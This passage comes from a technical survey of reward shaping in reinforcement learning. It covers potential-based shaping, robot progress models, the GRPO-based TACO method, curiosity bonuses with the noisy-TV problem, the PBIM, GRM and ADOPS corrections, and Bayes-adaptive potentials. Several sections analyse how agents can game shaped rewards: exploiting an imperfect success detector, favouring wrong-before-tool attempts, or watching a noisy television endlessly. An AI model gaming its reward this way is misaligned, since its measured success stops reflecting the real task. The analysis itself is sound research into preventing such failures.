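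The pilot experiment doesn't show whether the shaping helps, because the researchers set c = 0 to avoid spending weeks scoring every step with a 14-billion-parameter model on an ordinary processor. They compared PPO with an agent that received only the subgoals, using three runs of 30,000 steps in a small key-and-door grid world. PPO succeeded in 28.1% of episodes and the agent with subgoals in 9.3%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The program that detected completed subgoals looked for phrases such as "pick up" and "unlock the door", but the language model wrote instructions such as "Turn left to face east again", so no agent advanced past its first subgoal.

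A potential can also depend on more than its notation shows. In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a learned exploration bonus that preserves the optimal policy in theory. They write the potential as Φ(s), but calculate it from the predicted reward and next state for the action the agent took. As with look-ahead advice, the agent would therefore have to add the potential back before choosing an action. They also measure the predictions against the average of the current training batch, so the same state and action can have a different potential in each batch.

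### Progress models for robots

The same kind of potential can come from a model trained to judge progress across many robot tasks. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains one on about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people. Given images of the start, the goal and two moments in between, the model estimates what fraction of the work left at the first moment the robot has completed by the second. Going from 50% to 60% complete counts as 0.2, because it covers a fifth of what was left. If the task is less complete at the second moment, the model estimates what fraction of the earlier progress the robot has lost. The researchers adapt the model to a new task with a single demonstration and then use its progress estimate as the potential.

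They warn against rewarding the increase in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because it leaves out the discount factor. Suppose a robot has almost inserted a part, with progress at 0.9. A final push succeeds with probability p and otherwise knocks the part out of reach, which permanently returns progress to 0. Success gives a task reward of 1 and raises progress to 1.

- With the plain increase, waiting forever is worth 0 and pushing is worth p(1 + 0.1) − (1 − p)0.9 = 2p − 0.9. The robot should push only if p is above 0.45.
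- With γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and a final potential of 0, waiting forever is worth −0.9 and pushing is worth p − 0.9. The robot should push however small its chance is, as in the original task.

When Tan and colleagues removed the policy-invariant shaping, average success on three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robots tended to stop in states that were nearly good enough. Jeon and colleagues had left out the discount factor without such harm, but their humanoid already received a reward for its speed at every step.

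The claim that the full method preserves the optimal policy is weaker than it looks, because the task reward comes from the same model that estimates progress. The program gives a reward of 1 when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so that no person has to watch the robot. The theorem therefore applies to the policies that are optimal for this reward, which are the right ones only if the model correctly identifies success. In a separate test, the model correctly classified 167 of 180 recorded attempts, but a robot that trains against it may learn to seek out the situations in which it is wrong.

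The progress estimate is also not purely a function of the state. The researchers average three estimates, measured from the start, from the goal and from the previous moment. The estimate from the previous moment carries earlier errors forward. Suppose progress rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the robot then returns to its earlier state. The correct loss is a sixth of 0.6, but if the model estimates a fifth, this estimate ends at 0.48 instead of 0.5.

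In an optional version, the program largely keeps the previous progress value when the estimates from the start and the goal disagree, which suggests an unfamiliar situation. This protects the robot from sudden false rewards, but the potential then depends on the history, so the same unfamiliar state can have a high or a low potential. An agent whose values depend only on the current images cannot separate this potential from the value of the state.

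The table gives average success rates and the number of attempts the robot needed to reach 80% of its final success rate.

| Method | Simulation, 10 tasks | Attempts | Real robot, 8 tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Learning from success alone | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| Learning with the progress model | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

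In simulation, learning with the progress model took about 30% fewer attempts and barely changed the final result, as we would expect from a useful potential. The larger gain on real robots is harder to attribute to shaping, because the two learning methods also used different algorithms.

### Normalising rewards across a group of attempts

Language models that use tools have a similar problem to robots, since one reward at the end gives little information about which steps helped. Many developers train them with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same question. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and applies the result to every token in the attempt.

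Full potential-based shaping has no effect on this procedure if the program adds up each attempt's rewards before normalising. If there is no discounting and the final potential is 0, the shaping rewards in each attempt add up to −Φ(s₀). All attempts start from the same question, so this sum is the same for each, and subtracting the average removes it.

If the program normalises the rewards step by step instead, the shaping has an effect but is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. For example, with no discounting and potentials of 3 and 6 in cells 1 and 2 of the corridor, an attempt that goes straight from cell 1 to G receives shaping rewards of 3 and −6. An attempt that makes one extra round trip receives 3, −3, 3 and −6. Both total −3. The average of the six rewards is −1, so subtracting it adds 1 to every step, which favours longer attempts. The totals become −1 for the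 direct route and 1 for the longer one. Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, trained a model that can write code to crop or enlarge an image before answering a question about it. The program makes the model give a short answer before the tool call and another after it, and a rule-based checker scores each answer 1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is unreadable. The reward for the call is

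Δ = score after the call − score before the call

The researchers point out that Δ is a potential difference with γ = 1, where the potential of a state is the score of the answer the model would give there. Complete shaping would also subtract the second score when the episode ends. TACO leaves out that final subtraction, so Δ does not cancel and the agent can get more reward by taking a different route to the same answer.

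Suppose eight attempts all use the tool and end with the right answer. In seven of them, the model already had the right answer before the call, so Δ is 0. In the eighth, it was wrong before the call and right afterwards, so Δ is 2. The final answers all score the same, so they don't favour any attempt. Normalising Δ gives the eighth attempt 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The program weights these numbers by 0.15 and applies them to the whole attempt, including the reasoning before the call. Training therefore favours the attempt that was wrong before the call. Tracking how often models are right before the call during training would show whether they learn to exploit this.

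Taking the difference does prevent another way to inflate the reward. A model that writes the right answer into its reasoning before the call raises both scores, so Δ stays at 0. When the sum of the two scores was rewarded instead, the training reward rose fastest at first but ended below that of ordinary GRPO, and average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.5% instead of 72.0%.

TACO also switches off this reward when Δ is negative. The model then gains reward for useful calls without losing an equal amount for harmful ones, like the cyclist who was not penalised for riding away from the goal. A separate part of the method penalises harmful calls through the final answer, but the two parts no longer form a potential difference.

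Feng and colleagues concede most of this in their appendix. They note that they apply the reward to whole attempts after group normalisation, not to each step, and that the short answers only approximate the value of a state. They describe the link to potential-based shaping as "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". Their evidence for the method is its average accuracy of 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best of the other tool-using models of similar size.

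## Curiosity and novelty bonuses, and corrections that make them safe

When neither the designer nor a model can rate every state, as a potential requires, designers often reward the agent for exploring instead. They use an intrinsic reward, a bonus computed from the agent's own learning, which requires no knowledge of where the task reward is.

The simplest novelty bonus uses visit counts. An agent that enters a state for the nth time receives α/n, where α sets the size of the bonus, so new states give larger bonuses than familiar ones. Counting works poorly when the agent sees camera images, because the same image rarely appears twice, so many programs use prediction error instead. A separate network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the bonus is the size of its error. As the network learns, the bonus shrinks for observations it can predict. A third kind of bonus, information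 gain, measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If the agent thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, trying the handle gives it one bit of information, and trying it again gives none.

None of these bonuses is a function F(s, a, s′) of a single transition. In the corridor with α = 1, moving from cell 0 to cell 1 earns a bonus of 1 the first time and 1/2 the second time, although the state, action and next state are the same. Forbes and colleagues point out that this is true of almost all the intrinsic rewards in use, so the 1999 theorem does not apply to them directly. Adding the visit counts to the state would make the bonus a function of the transition, but it would still not be potential-based, because its discounted total would depend on the agent's route.

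### Bonuses that keep paying

An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep earning the bonus forever by watching leaves move in the wind, because it can never predict every pixel. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues describe this problem in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) and address it by predicting only the image features that the agent's actions can influence.

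This doesn't help when the agent's own actions trigger the randomness. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites the experiment as evidence that Pathak's method is vulnerable too. A better model would not have solved the problem, because, as Burda and colleagues explain, the expected bonus equals the entropy of the transition even with a perfect model of the probabilities. With eight equally likely channels, that is 3 bits per channel change.

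Suppose such a television is on the left wall of the corridor, and moving left in cell 0 changes the channel. Each change gives a bonus of 1, and the agent already knows the rest of the corridor well enough to get no bonus there. Watching forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 8.1 for walking to G. Watching is worth more than walking to G for any bonus above 0.81.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests curiosity bonuses in a grid of 900 cells. In 450 of them, the agent sees the same image on every visit, while the other 450 show 200 random black or white pixels that change each time. After 35,000 steps, a model trained by an agent that moved at random had an average error of 2.35 on the fixed images. With prediction error as the bonus, the average error was 7.11, about the same as guessing 0.5 for every pixel, because the agent had spent its time in the noisy cells, where there was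 nothing to learn. Rewarding improvement in the predictions, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, gave an error of 2.94, which is much better but still worse than moving at random.

Other remedies change what the bonus measures. In random network distillation (RND), the bonus is the error of a network that learns to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The correct output for an image never changes, so the error falls as the agent sees that image repeatedly. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes RIDE, which rewards actions that change the state a lot and reduces the reward for states already visited in the episode. But *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), which treats novelty bonuses as estimates of the value of information, points out that a television showing an endless series of new images can still defeat them. RND also tends to make agents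 seek danger once they have seen everything that is easy to reach.

Rewarding accurate predictions instead of surprise fails when the agent can stare at a blank wall. It predicts the next image perfectly, so it collects the bonus at every step. Like the bonus for staying alive, this can make the agent in the corridor avoid G. The agent learns nothing from watching the wall or the television, but in both cases its bonus never falls.

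Even a bonus that shrinks with repeated visits can delay an agent. Suppose an agent is one move from a goal worth 1. Waiting a step reduces the goal's discounted value by 1 − γ but earns a bonus of α/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the agent has been in its current state. With γ = 0.995 and α = 0.025, the reduction is 0.005, while the next three bonuses, starting from n = 1, are 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.0063. Waiting three times before finishing is therefore optimal in the shaped task.

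### Repaying the bonus at the end

In 2024, Forbes and colleagues proposed potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM, which takes the bonuses back on the last move of the episode. Let Uₜ be the discounted sum of the bonuses from time t until the end. Then

Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁

which is γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ with Φₜ = −Uₜ. Any bonus is therefore already a potential difference, although nobody knows the potential until the episode is over. This alone doesn't make it safe, because Uₜ depends on what the agent does next. PBIM removes this dependence by choosing a suitable final potential instead of setting it to 0. In an episode of N moves, the agent receives the ordinary bonus on every move except the last, where it receives

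−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + …)

with one term for each earlier move. Dividing by powers of γ works like charging interest, so that each repayment has the same discounted value as the original bonus.

For example, suppose the agent changes the channel twice and then walks to G. With the uncorrected bonus, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9⁴ × 10 = 8.46, more than the 8.1 for walking straight there. PBIM subtracts 1/0.9⁴ + 1/0.9³ = 2.90 from the reward for the last move. The discounted value of this penalty is 1.9, which cancels the bonus for changing channels, so the return is only 6.56.

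The correction must also work in the middle of an episode, after the agent has already collected some bonuses. From time t onwards, the discounted total of the remaining bonuses and the repayment is

−(F₀/γᵗ + F₁/γᵗ⁻¹ + … + Fₜ₋₁/γ)

This is the amount still to be subtracted from the agent's reward for past bonuses. It is the same for every action the agent can take now, so it doesn't change which action is best for the task.

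The proof assumes that every episode ends, because in an endless episode the agent could keep collecting bonuses that are never offset. It also assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on actions the agent takes later. Visit counts, prediction error and RND meet this condition. Empowerment, which rewards an agent for being in states where its future actions have a lot of influence, generally does not.

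When the bonuses are always positive, PBIM makes the start of an episode look good and the end look bad, which can discourage an agent from approaching a distant goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the running average of the bonus on every move except the last. The bonuses and the correction on the last move then both average about 0.

### Choosing when to repay

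In a second paper, Forbes and colleagues generalised PBIM to allow repayment at other times. Their method, Generalized Reward Matching or GRM, uses a matching function m(t, i), the share of the bonus from time i that the agent repays at time t. The corrected bonus is

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ m(t, i) Fᵢ / γᵗ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs over all i from 0 to t. For each bonus, the shares must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the agent may not repay a bonus before receiving it. As in PBIM, neither the bonus nor the matching may depend on later actions. At any moment, the only amount outstanding is then the unpaid part of earlier bonuses, which the next action cannot change.

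Forbes and colleagues tested matching functions that offset each bonus D moves later, or on the last move if that comes first. The table shows the corrected bonuses for the same five-move episode.

| Move | Original bonus | GRM, D = 1 | GRM, D = 2 | PBIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change channel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change channel | 1 | −0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 → 1 | 0 | −1.11 | −1.23 | 0 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.23 | 0 |
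| 2 → G | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.90 |
| Discounted total | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a delay of D = 0, GRM subtracts each bonus in the same step it is given, so the agent receives no net bonus. With a delay longer than the episode, GRM is the same as PBIM. With D = 1, the corrected bonus is Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ, which is the look-back advice of Wiewiora and colleagues with the bonus as the potential.

Forbes and colleagues also prove that every potential-based reward that meets their safety condition can be written as a GRM reward. GRM therefore adds no safe rewards beyond the potential-based ones, but it gives designers a simple way to convert a bonus into a safe potential-based reward. Designers can't use the theorem to choose the delay.

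### Results in the grid worlds

The main test used DoorKey-8×8, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a limit of 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of visits to a position in the current episode, counted separately with and without the key. Forbes and colleagues trained PPO agents for 10 million steps, using a recurrent network to give them memory. The table shows the results for α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the setting in which the bonus changed the optimal policy most often.

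| Reward | Steps until performance settled | Final episode length |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Never | 634.8 |
| Uncorrected bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | Never | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

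The agents could not learn the task without a bonus, but with the uncorrected bonus they learned a slow route. GRM with a delay of 10 removed most of the wasted steps and converged about five times as fast. PBIM failed completely without normalisation. At the end of training, the normalised version still took about 14 more steps than GRM with a delay of 10, although both methods preserve the same optimal policies.

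The corrections mattered less when α was 0.005 and γ was 0.99, because the uncorrected bonus rarely made delay worthwhile. Agents with the uncorrected bonus settled after 1.46 million steps, sooner than agents with normalised PBIM (1.67 million) or no bonus (2.95 million), and all three had similar final episode lengths. Agents with unnormalised GRM and a delay of 10 settled even sooner, after 1.01 million steps. These comparisons appear to use one training run for each reward, with 16 copies of the environment in parallel, so they provide little evidence of how much the results would vary between runs.

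Forbes and colleagues also tested whether the corrections would stop a useless bonus from distracting the agent, using a cliff-walking task that ordinary Q-learning solves easily. They used RND, slowed its learning and multiplied its bonus by 1,000 so that the bonus would not fade. In the first paper, agents with the uncorrected bonus or unnormalised PBIM never reached the goal, while agents with normalised PBIM did as well as those without a bonus. In the second paper, random exploration faded faster, and the uncorrected agents eventually learned but took about 4,000 episodes instead of 500. Only agents without a bonus and agents using GRM with a delay of 1 consistently found the shortest route.

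The two papers report conflicting results on the task with a longer cliff. In the first, agents with normalised PBIM earned more reward than agents without a bonus, though neither learned a stable route. In the second, which states the same settings, both groups averaged about 48 out of a possible 49 in the final test. This task is therefore weak evidence that PBIM speeds up learning.

### What late repayment does to the guidance

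If the corrections always cancel the bonuses, an agent that learns from complete returns gets no guidance from them on average, as with ordinary potentials. This is because, whatever the agent does next, its future bonuses and corrections add up to minus the total of the bonuses not yet canceled.

The bonus guides the agent because the agent fails to connect it with the later deduction that cancels it. Forbes and colleagues therefore delay the deduction so that the agent keeps exploring for longer. In Laud's terms, this lengthens the reward horizon for discovering that the bonus is worthless. They suggest that PBIM was slower than the uncorrected bonus in the easier DoorKey setting because the agent learned to ignore the bonus before it had solved the task.

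But the same failure can make the agent overvalue the bonus. Suppose a Q-learning agent in the corridor has a table indexed only by cell and action, and all its episodes end at G. Under PBIM, the repayment always lowers the entry for moving into G, while the entry for changing the channel keeps its bonus. If the table gives going right from cell 0 a value of v, changing the channel once more seems to be worth 1 + 0.9v. This is higher than v whenever v is below 10, and v can never be above 8.1. A larger repayment lowers v, which widens the gap in favor of changing the channel.

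This doesn't contradict the proof, which compares the returns of whole episodes. The table cannot record how much bonus will be deducted later. The cliff-walking agents used such tables, which may be one reason unnormalised PBIM failed there, although Forbes and colleagues attribute the failure to the bias against ending episodes. The DoorKey agents had a memory, so they could in principle keep track of the coming deduction.

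The correction needed to cancel a bonus also grows with the delay. In DoorKey with γ = 0.995, canceling a bonus of 1 from the first move of a 640-move episode means subtracting about 25 on the last move. A delay of 10 moves keeps the correction below 1.06, which may explain why the shorter delay worked more reliably.

### Changing only the bonuses that would mislead

PBIM and GRM ensure that the remaining bonuses have the same total whatever the agent does next, which is more than safety requires. For example, doubling the task reward is safe, but no GRM reward can do this. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed ADOPS, which adjusts a bonus only if the bonus would otherwise change the agent's preferences.

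ADOPS keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. Let V_R and Q_R be the values that count only the task reward, and V_F the value that counts only the bonus. For an action a that leads from s to s′, the program calculates a limit

L = V_R(s) − Q_R(s, a) + V_F(s) − γV_F(s′)

This is the bonus that would make the action exactly as good as the agent's usual behaviour when both kinds of reward count. The corrected bonus is then

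- the smaller of F and L − ε, if the action is worse for the task than the usual behaviour;
- the larger of F and L, if it is at least as good.

The small positive number ε breaks the tie against actions that are worse for the task.

An ideal version of the method is given the optimal values. In cell 0 of the corridor, V_R is 8.1 and Q_R for changing the channel is 7.29. An agent that walks to G collects no bonus, so V_F is 0. The limit is therefore 0.81, and ADOPS cuts the bonus from 1 to just under 0.81. The agent loses 0.81 by waiting a step and gains slightly less than that from the television, so it walks to G. ADOPS would leave an original bonus of 0.5 unchanged.

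The method allows episodes that never end and bonuses that depend on later actions. In practice, though, the program doesn't know the optimal values, so it uses a critic's estimates of the values under the agent's current policy. The proof for this version first assumes that these estimates are exact. It also assumes that training never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. Forbes and colleagues extend the result to approximate values by assuming that the errors are bounded and that the learning algorithm converges.

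### When the value estimates are wrong

ADOPS cannot steer an agent towards G until the agent has found G by chance. Before then, the critic estimates a task value of 0 for every action, so changing the channel looks as good for the task as anything else. If the agent always moves left and watches the television, its bonus values are 10 in cell 0 and 9 in cell 1. In cell 0, ADOPS leaves the bonus for changing the channel at 1 and gives the agent 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9 for moving right. Both actions are then worth 10 in total, so the agent has no reason to prefer either one.

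The problem is smaller when the estimates are good, but it remains. With the ideal values, changing the channel is worth 8.1 − ε and going right is worth 8.1. Forbes and colleagues set ε to 0.0000001 in their experiments, so even a tiny error in the critic could reverse the agent's choice. The two actions differed by 0.81 in the original task. Potential-based shaping would have preserved that difference, but ADOPS can reduce it to almost nothing. An agent that watches forever still scores 0 on the task, so although the optimal policy is unchanged, an agent that comes very close to the best shaped return may be far from the best task return.

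Because the critic's estimates are worst early in training, Forbes and colleagues also tested a variant called ADOPES. It starts with the uncorrected bonus and gradually strengthens the correction until it matches that of ADOPS at the end of training. This avoids relying on an untrained critic, but at the beginning the agent has no protection against being misled by the bonus.

### Montezuma's Revenge

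Forbes and colleagues compared all these methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose rewards are so rare that agents usually need an exploration bonus to find any. They used PPO with RND as the bonus. They also tested PIES, which gradually reduces the bonus, and set it to reach 0 halfway through training.

| Method | Runs | Final task reward compared with uncorrected RND |
|---|---|---|
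| PBIM, both versions | 1 each | No task reward at all |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| GRM, D = 1 | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| PIES | 20 | Lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher, but not reported as significant |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |
| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | Higher, but not reported as significant |

PBIM failed because the amounts it subtracts to cancel earlier bonuses were too large. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for the bonus was 0.99, so cancelling a bonus of 1 from the start could mean subtracting about 4 × 10¹⁹ at the end. Forbes and colleagues observed rewards of roughly this magnitude. The agent's policy almost immediately converged to standing still, and the agent never explored again. GRM did best with the shortest delay, whereas a delay of 10 had been the most reliable in DoorKey.

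PIES did well at first, but its performance fell as the bonus approached 0 and never recovered. The ADOPS agents kept receiving a bonus throughout training, and all three versions significantly outperformed PIES. This supports the idea that agents in this game still need the bonus after they start finding rewards.

The evidence that ADOPS improves on ordinary RND is weaker. Only ADOPES did significantly better than RND, and correcting its p-value for the three versions tested would raise it from 0.038 to about 0.11. The size of the bonus may also have affected the results. ADOPES learned faster with half the bonus, and Forbes and colleagues think PIES did well early on because the usual RND bonus is too large for this game. Testing uncorrected RND with half the bonus would help show how much of the improvement comes from the correction.

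## Shaping that depends on what the agent has learned

PBIM, GRM and ADOPS keep a novelty bonus from changing the best policy, but the designer must still supply the bonus. A designer can also base shaping on the value of knowledge. If the state of the decision problem includes everything the agent has observed, the designer can define a potential that depends on what the agent knows as well as where it is.

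### A caterpillar that has to learn

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, in *BAMDP Shaping*, explain the idea with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there gives a reward of 21 at every step. Moving to a neighbouring bush gives a reward of −5, as does moving back. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, so the bush is empty with probability 0.9. Otherwise, every bite there gives a reward of 150. The caterpillar knows these probabilities but not whether the bush has food. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

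A caterpillar that knew whether the bush had food would face an ordinary MDP. If the bush is empty, it should stay where it is, which is worth 21 / (1 − 0.95) = 420. If the bush has food, it should move there, which is worth −5 + 0.95 × 150 / 0.05 = 2,845. A caterpillar that doesn't know faces a different problem, because inspecting the bush changes what it knows.

This problem is a Bayes-adaptive MDP, or BAMDP. Its states are pairs ⟨s, h⟩, where s is the physical state and h is the history, meaning all the states, actions and rewards the agent has observed so far. The agent starts with a prior p(M), a probability for each environment M it might be in, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

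p(M | h) ∝ p(h | M) p(M)

The rewards and transition probabilities of the BAMDP are averages over the possible environments, weighted by these updated probabilities. The agent's uncertainty is therefore represented as chance. The caterpillar's first bite at the bush gives 150 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9, and everything after that bite is deterministic.

If the bush turns out to be empty, the caterpillar gets 0 for the bite, pays 5 to return and then eats at the weed forever. Counted from the bite, this is worth 0 − 0.95 × 5 + 0.95² × 420 = 374.3. If there is food, staying at the bush is worth 150 / 0.05 = 3,000. The value of inspecting is therefore

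−5 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374.3) = 600

This is more than the 420 for staying, so the caterpillar should inspect the bush, although it will probably find nothing.

A policy for a BAMDP chooses an action for each combination of state and history, so it is a complete learning algorithm. At the weed, the best policy leaves if the caterpillar has not yet seen the bush and eats if the caterpillar has found the bush empty. No policy that depends only on the physical state can do both. The learning algorithm with the highest expected return under the prior is called Bayes-optimal.

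Many standard algorithms, including Q-learning and policy-gradient methods, act roughly as if their beliefs will never change. A caterpillar that planned this way would stay at the weed, because staying is worth 420 and moving to the bush for good is worth −5 + 0.95 × 15 / 0.05 = 280. It would not consider the plan worth 600, because that plan depends on what the caterpillar finds. These algorithms therefore need random actions or a bonus to make them explore.

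Bayes-optimal learning does not always find the best policy for the environment the agent is in. With γ below about 0.82, inspecting is not worth the lost reward and delay, so the Bayes-optimal learner stays at the weed even in the one case in ten where the bush has food. The same happens with γ = 0.95 if the chance of food is below about 2.8%.

Computing the Bayes-optimal algorithm is intractable except in special cases, because the number of histories grows quickly. An agent with two actions has more than a million possible action sequences after 20 moves.

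### Information and opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of a BAMDP state into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent could expect from physical state s if it had learned nothing, V∗(⟨s, h₀⟩). The value of information is the difference that its history makes:

V∗(⟨s, h⟩) − V∗(⟨s, h₀⟩)

The caterpillar's values are as follows.

| Situation | Total value | Opportunity | Information |
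|---|---|---|---|
| At the weed, nothing learned | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| At the bush, nothing learned | 637 | 637 | 0 |
| At the bush, after finding food | 3,000 | 637 | 2,363 |
| At the bush, after finding it empty | 394 | 637 | −243 |

The negative entry arises because the definition compares the informed caterpillar's 420 with the 600 it had expected before it learned that the bush was empty. The information still helps, because it saves the caterpillar a wasted trip. When the bush is empty, a caterpillar at the weed would earn 420 if it knew this and 351 if it didn't. Averaged over both outcomes, the information from the first bite is worth about 18.

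This division helps sort the many bonuses designers use. Novelty, prediction error and information gain are all attempts to measure the value of information. Rewards for approaching a goal, or for a robot's possession of a ball, give the agent knowledge about opportunity that it lacks at the start. Penalties for unpredictable situations also concern opportunity, but they steer the agent away from states it might overrate.

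Some bonuses combine the two. Empowerment, for example, can be written as the variety of the agent's actions minus the uncertainty about which action led to the next state. The first term encourages the agent to vary its actions, and the second discourages it from entering states where its actions no longer affect what happens next. This would explain why agents in earlier experiments hid from predators in a tiny corner, where they had few places to go but stayed alive.

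A bonus misleads the agent when it does not match the value it stands for. For example, a bonus for prediction error can keep an agent watching a noisy television, which stays unpredictable even though the agent learns nothing useful from it. A penalty for unpredictability can also mislead. A driverless taxi with such a penalty might avoid Times Square because the advertisements there keep changing, although they pose no danger to the car.

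### Potentials over beliefs

Eck, Soh and colleagues had already based potentials on an agent's beliefs in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (2013). In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state directly, so it keeps a probability for each state it might be in. Their potential is a function of these probabilities. It can be the average of an ordinary potential, weighted by the probabilities, or a measure of how certain the agent is, regardless of which state it thinks is likely.

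They tested this on planners that look only a few moves ahead. In the RockSample task, a robot checks rocks of unknown quality and gets a reward of 10 for sampling a good rock, −10 for a bad one and 10 for leaving the area. Planners with short horizons tended to take the guaranteed 10 for leaving. A potential that favoured becoming certain about the rocks before leaving led to a much higher task reward. Two other potentials helped at the shortest horizons and never did significantly worse than no shaping. As with other planners that stop early, much of the benefit comes from the potential of the last belief in the plan.

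*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the weighted average for an agent that follows a task in stages but can't be sure which stage it has reached. Suppose having a key has a potential of 10 and not having it has a potential of 0. If new evidence raises the probability that the agent has the key from 0.5 to 0.9, the average potential rises from 5 to 9, and the shaping reward with γ = 0.9 is 0.9 × 9 − 5 = 3.1. The agent receives this reward when it gets the evidence, even if it picked up the key several moves ago.

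Kim, Lim and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, applied potentials to BAMDPs. They assumed that the agent knows the reward function but not the transition probabilities, so counts of the observed transitions can summarise the history. To compute one of their potentials, they drew several possible environments from the agent's current belief, solved each as an ordinary MDP and averaged the optimal values, giving more weight to environments that fit the agent's experience.

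This average can guide a search, but it omits the value of gathering information. In the caterpillar's two environments, the weed's potential is 0.1 × 2,845 + 0.9 × 420 = 662.5. This is higher than the true value of 600 because the average is calculated as if the caterpillar will know where the food is without looking. The bush's potential is 654.6. The shaped reward is then about −12 for eating at the weed and −46 for going to the bush, so a caterpillar that looked one step ahead would stay. The guarantee still holds, but the planner has to look further ahead to find that inspecting is better.

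Kim and colleagues also found that shaping can leave a search unchanged. Their planner builds a tree of possible futures and keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each belief. If it subtracts the potential from both bounds at the start, it explores the same tree as it would without shaping. They therefore subtracted the potential only from the lower bound and used one constant for the upper bound. They report significantly better learning on standard benchmark problems. The planner also stores the potential of each pair of state and belief it evaluates, so that later samples can't give that pair a different value.

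Marom and Rosman (2018), in *Belief Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, took a different route that does not use a difference of potentials. The designer gives a prior belief about the reward for a move, and the agent receives an estimate that combines this belief with what it has observed. If the true reward is always μ, the designer's guess is μ₀ and the agent has made the move n times, it receives

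(λμ₀ + nμ) / (λ + n)

where λ sets how slowly the guess fades. They proved that Q-learning still finds the optimal policy if it meets its usual convergence conditions and the prior does not rule out the true reward distribution.

In a 10 by 10 grid where the agent had to make a jump that succeeded one time in five, agents with well-chosen priors learned the best route almost immediately. Agents with potentials over states or actions took about 50 episodes, and agents without shaping took about 700. But with a guess of 100 and λ = 10,000, agents that had learned the route began to step in and out of the jumping-off point after about 500 episodes. Even after 10,000 visits to a move with a true reward of −1, the agent would still receive a reward of 49.5 for it. The guarantee applies only in the limit, and training may end well before then.

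They also trained backgammon networks. After 10,000 games, a network with detailed priors won almost 45% of the points against a fixed opponent. An ordinary network needed 24,000 games to reach that level. A network that received the same bonuses without fading never reached 50%. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also aims to let guidance disappear. It defines exploration bonuses on the agent's belief about the environment, so that the agent's values realign with the task as training goes on.

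### Rewarding a change in knowledge

Lidayan and colleagues define a potential φ over whole histories, with the shaping reward

F = γφ(history now) − φ(history one step earlier)

This is called a BAMDP potential-based shaping function. A simpler name is "knowledge potential", although φ can also depend on the physical state, which is part of the history. For example, φ could be the number of different cells an agent has visited, or the accuracy of its predictions.

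The ideal knowledge potential is V∗ of the BAMDP. With this potential, the caterpillar's shaped reward is −5 + 0.95 × 637 − 600 = 0 for going to the bush and 21 + 0.95 × 600 − 600 = −9 for eating at the weed. A caterpillar that considers only the next reward would therefore inspect the bush. It loses 9 with each bite it takes before inspecting, and taking such bites forever loses 9 / 0.05 = 180, which is the difference between 600 and 420. Lidayan and colleagues show that the shortfall of any learning algorithm is a discounted sum of losses like these. A bonus helps if it leads the agent to actions with smaller losses.

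Their Theorem 4.2 is the BAMDP counterpart of the 1999 theorem. If F comes from a knowledge potential, a learning algorithm is Bayes-optimal for the shaped BAMDP exactly when it is Bayes-optimal for the original. If F has any other form, it changes the best learning algorithm in at least one BAMDP. The first half holds because the shaping rewards telescope to −φ(h₀), which the agent cannot influence because h₀ is its initial history.

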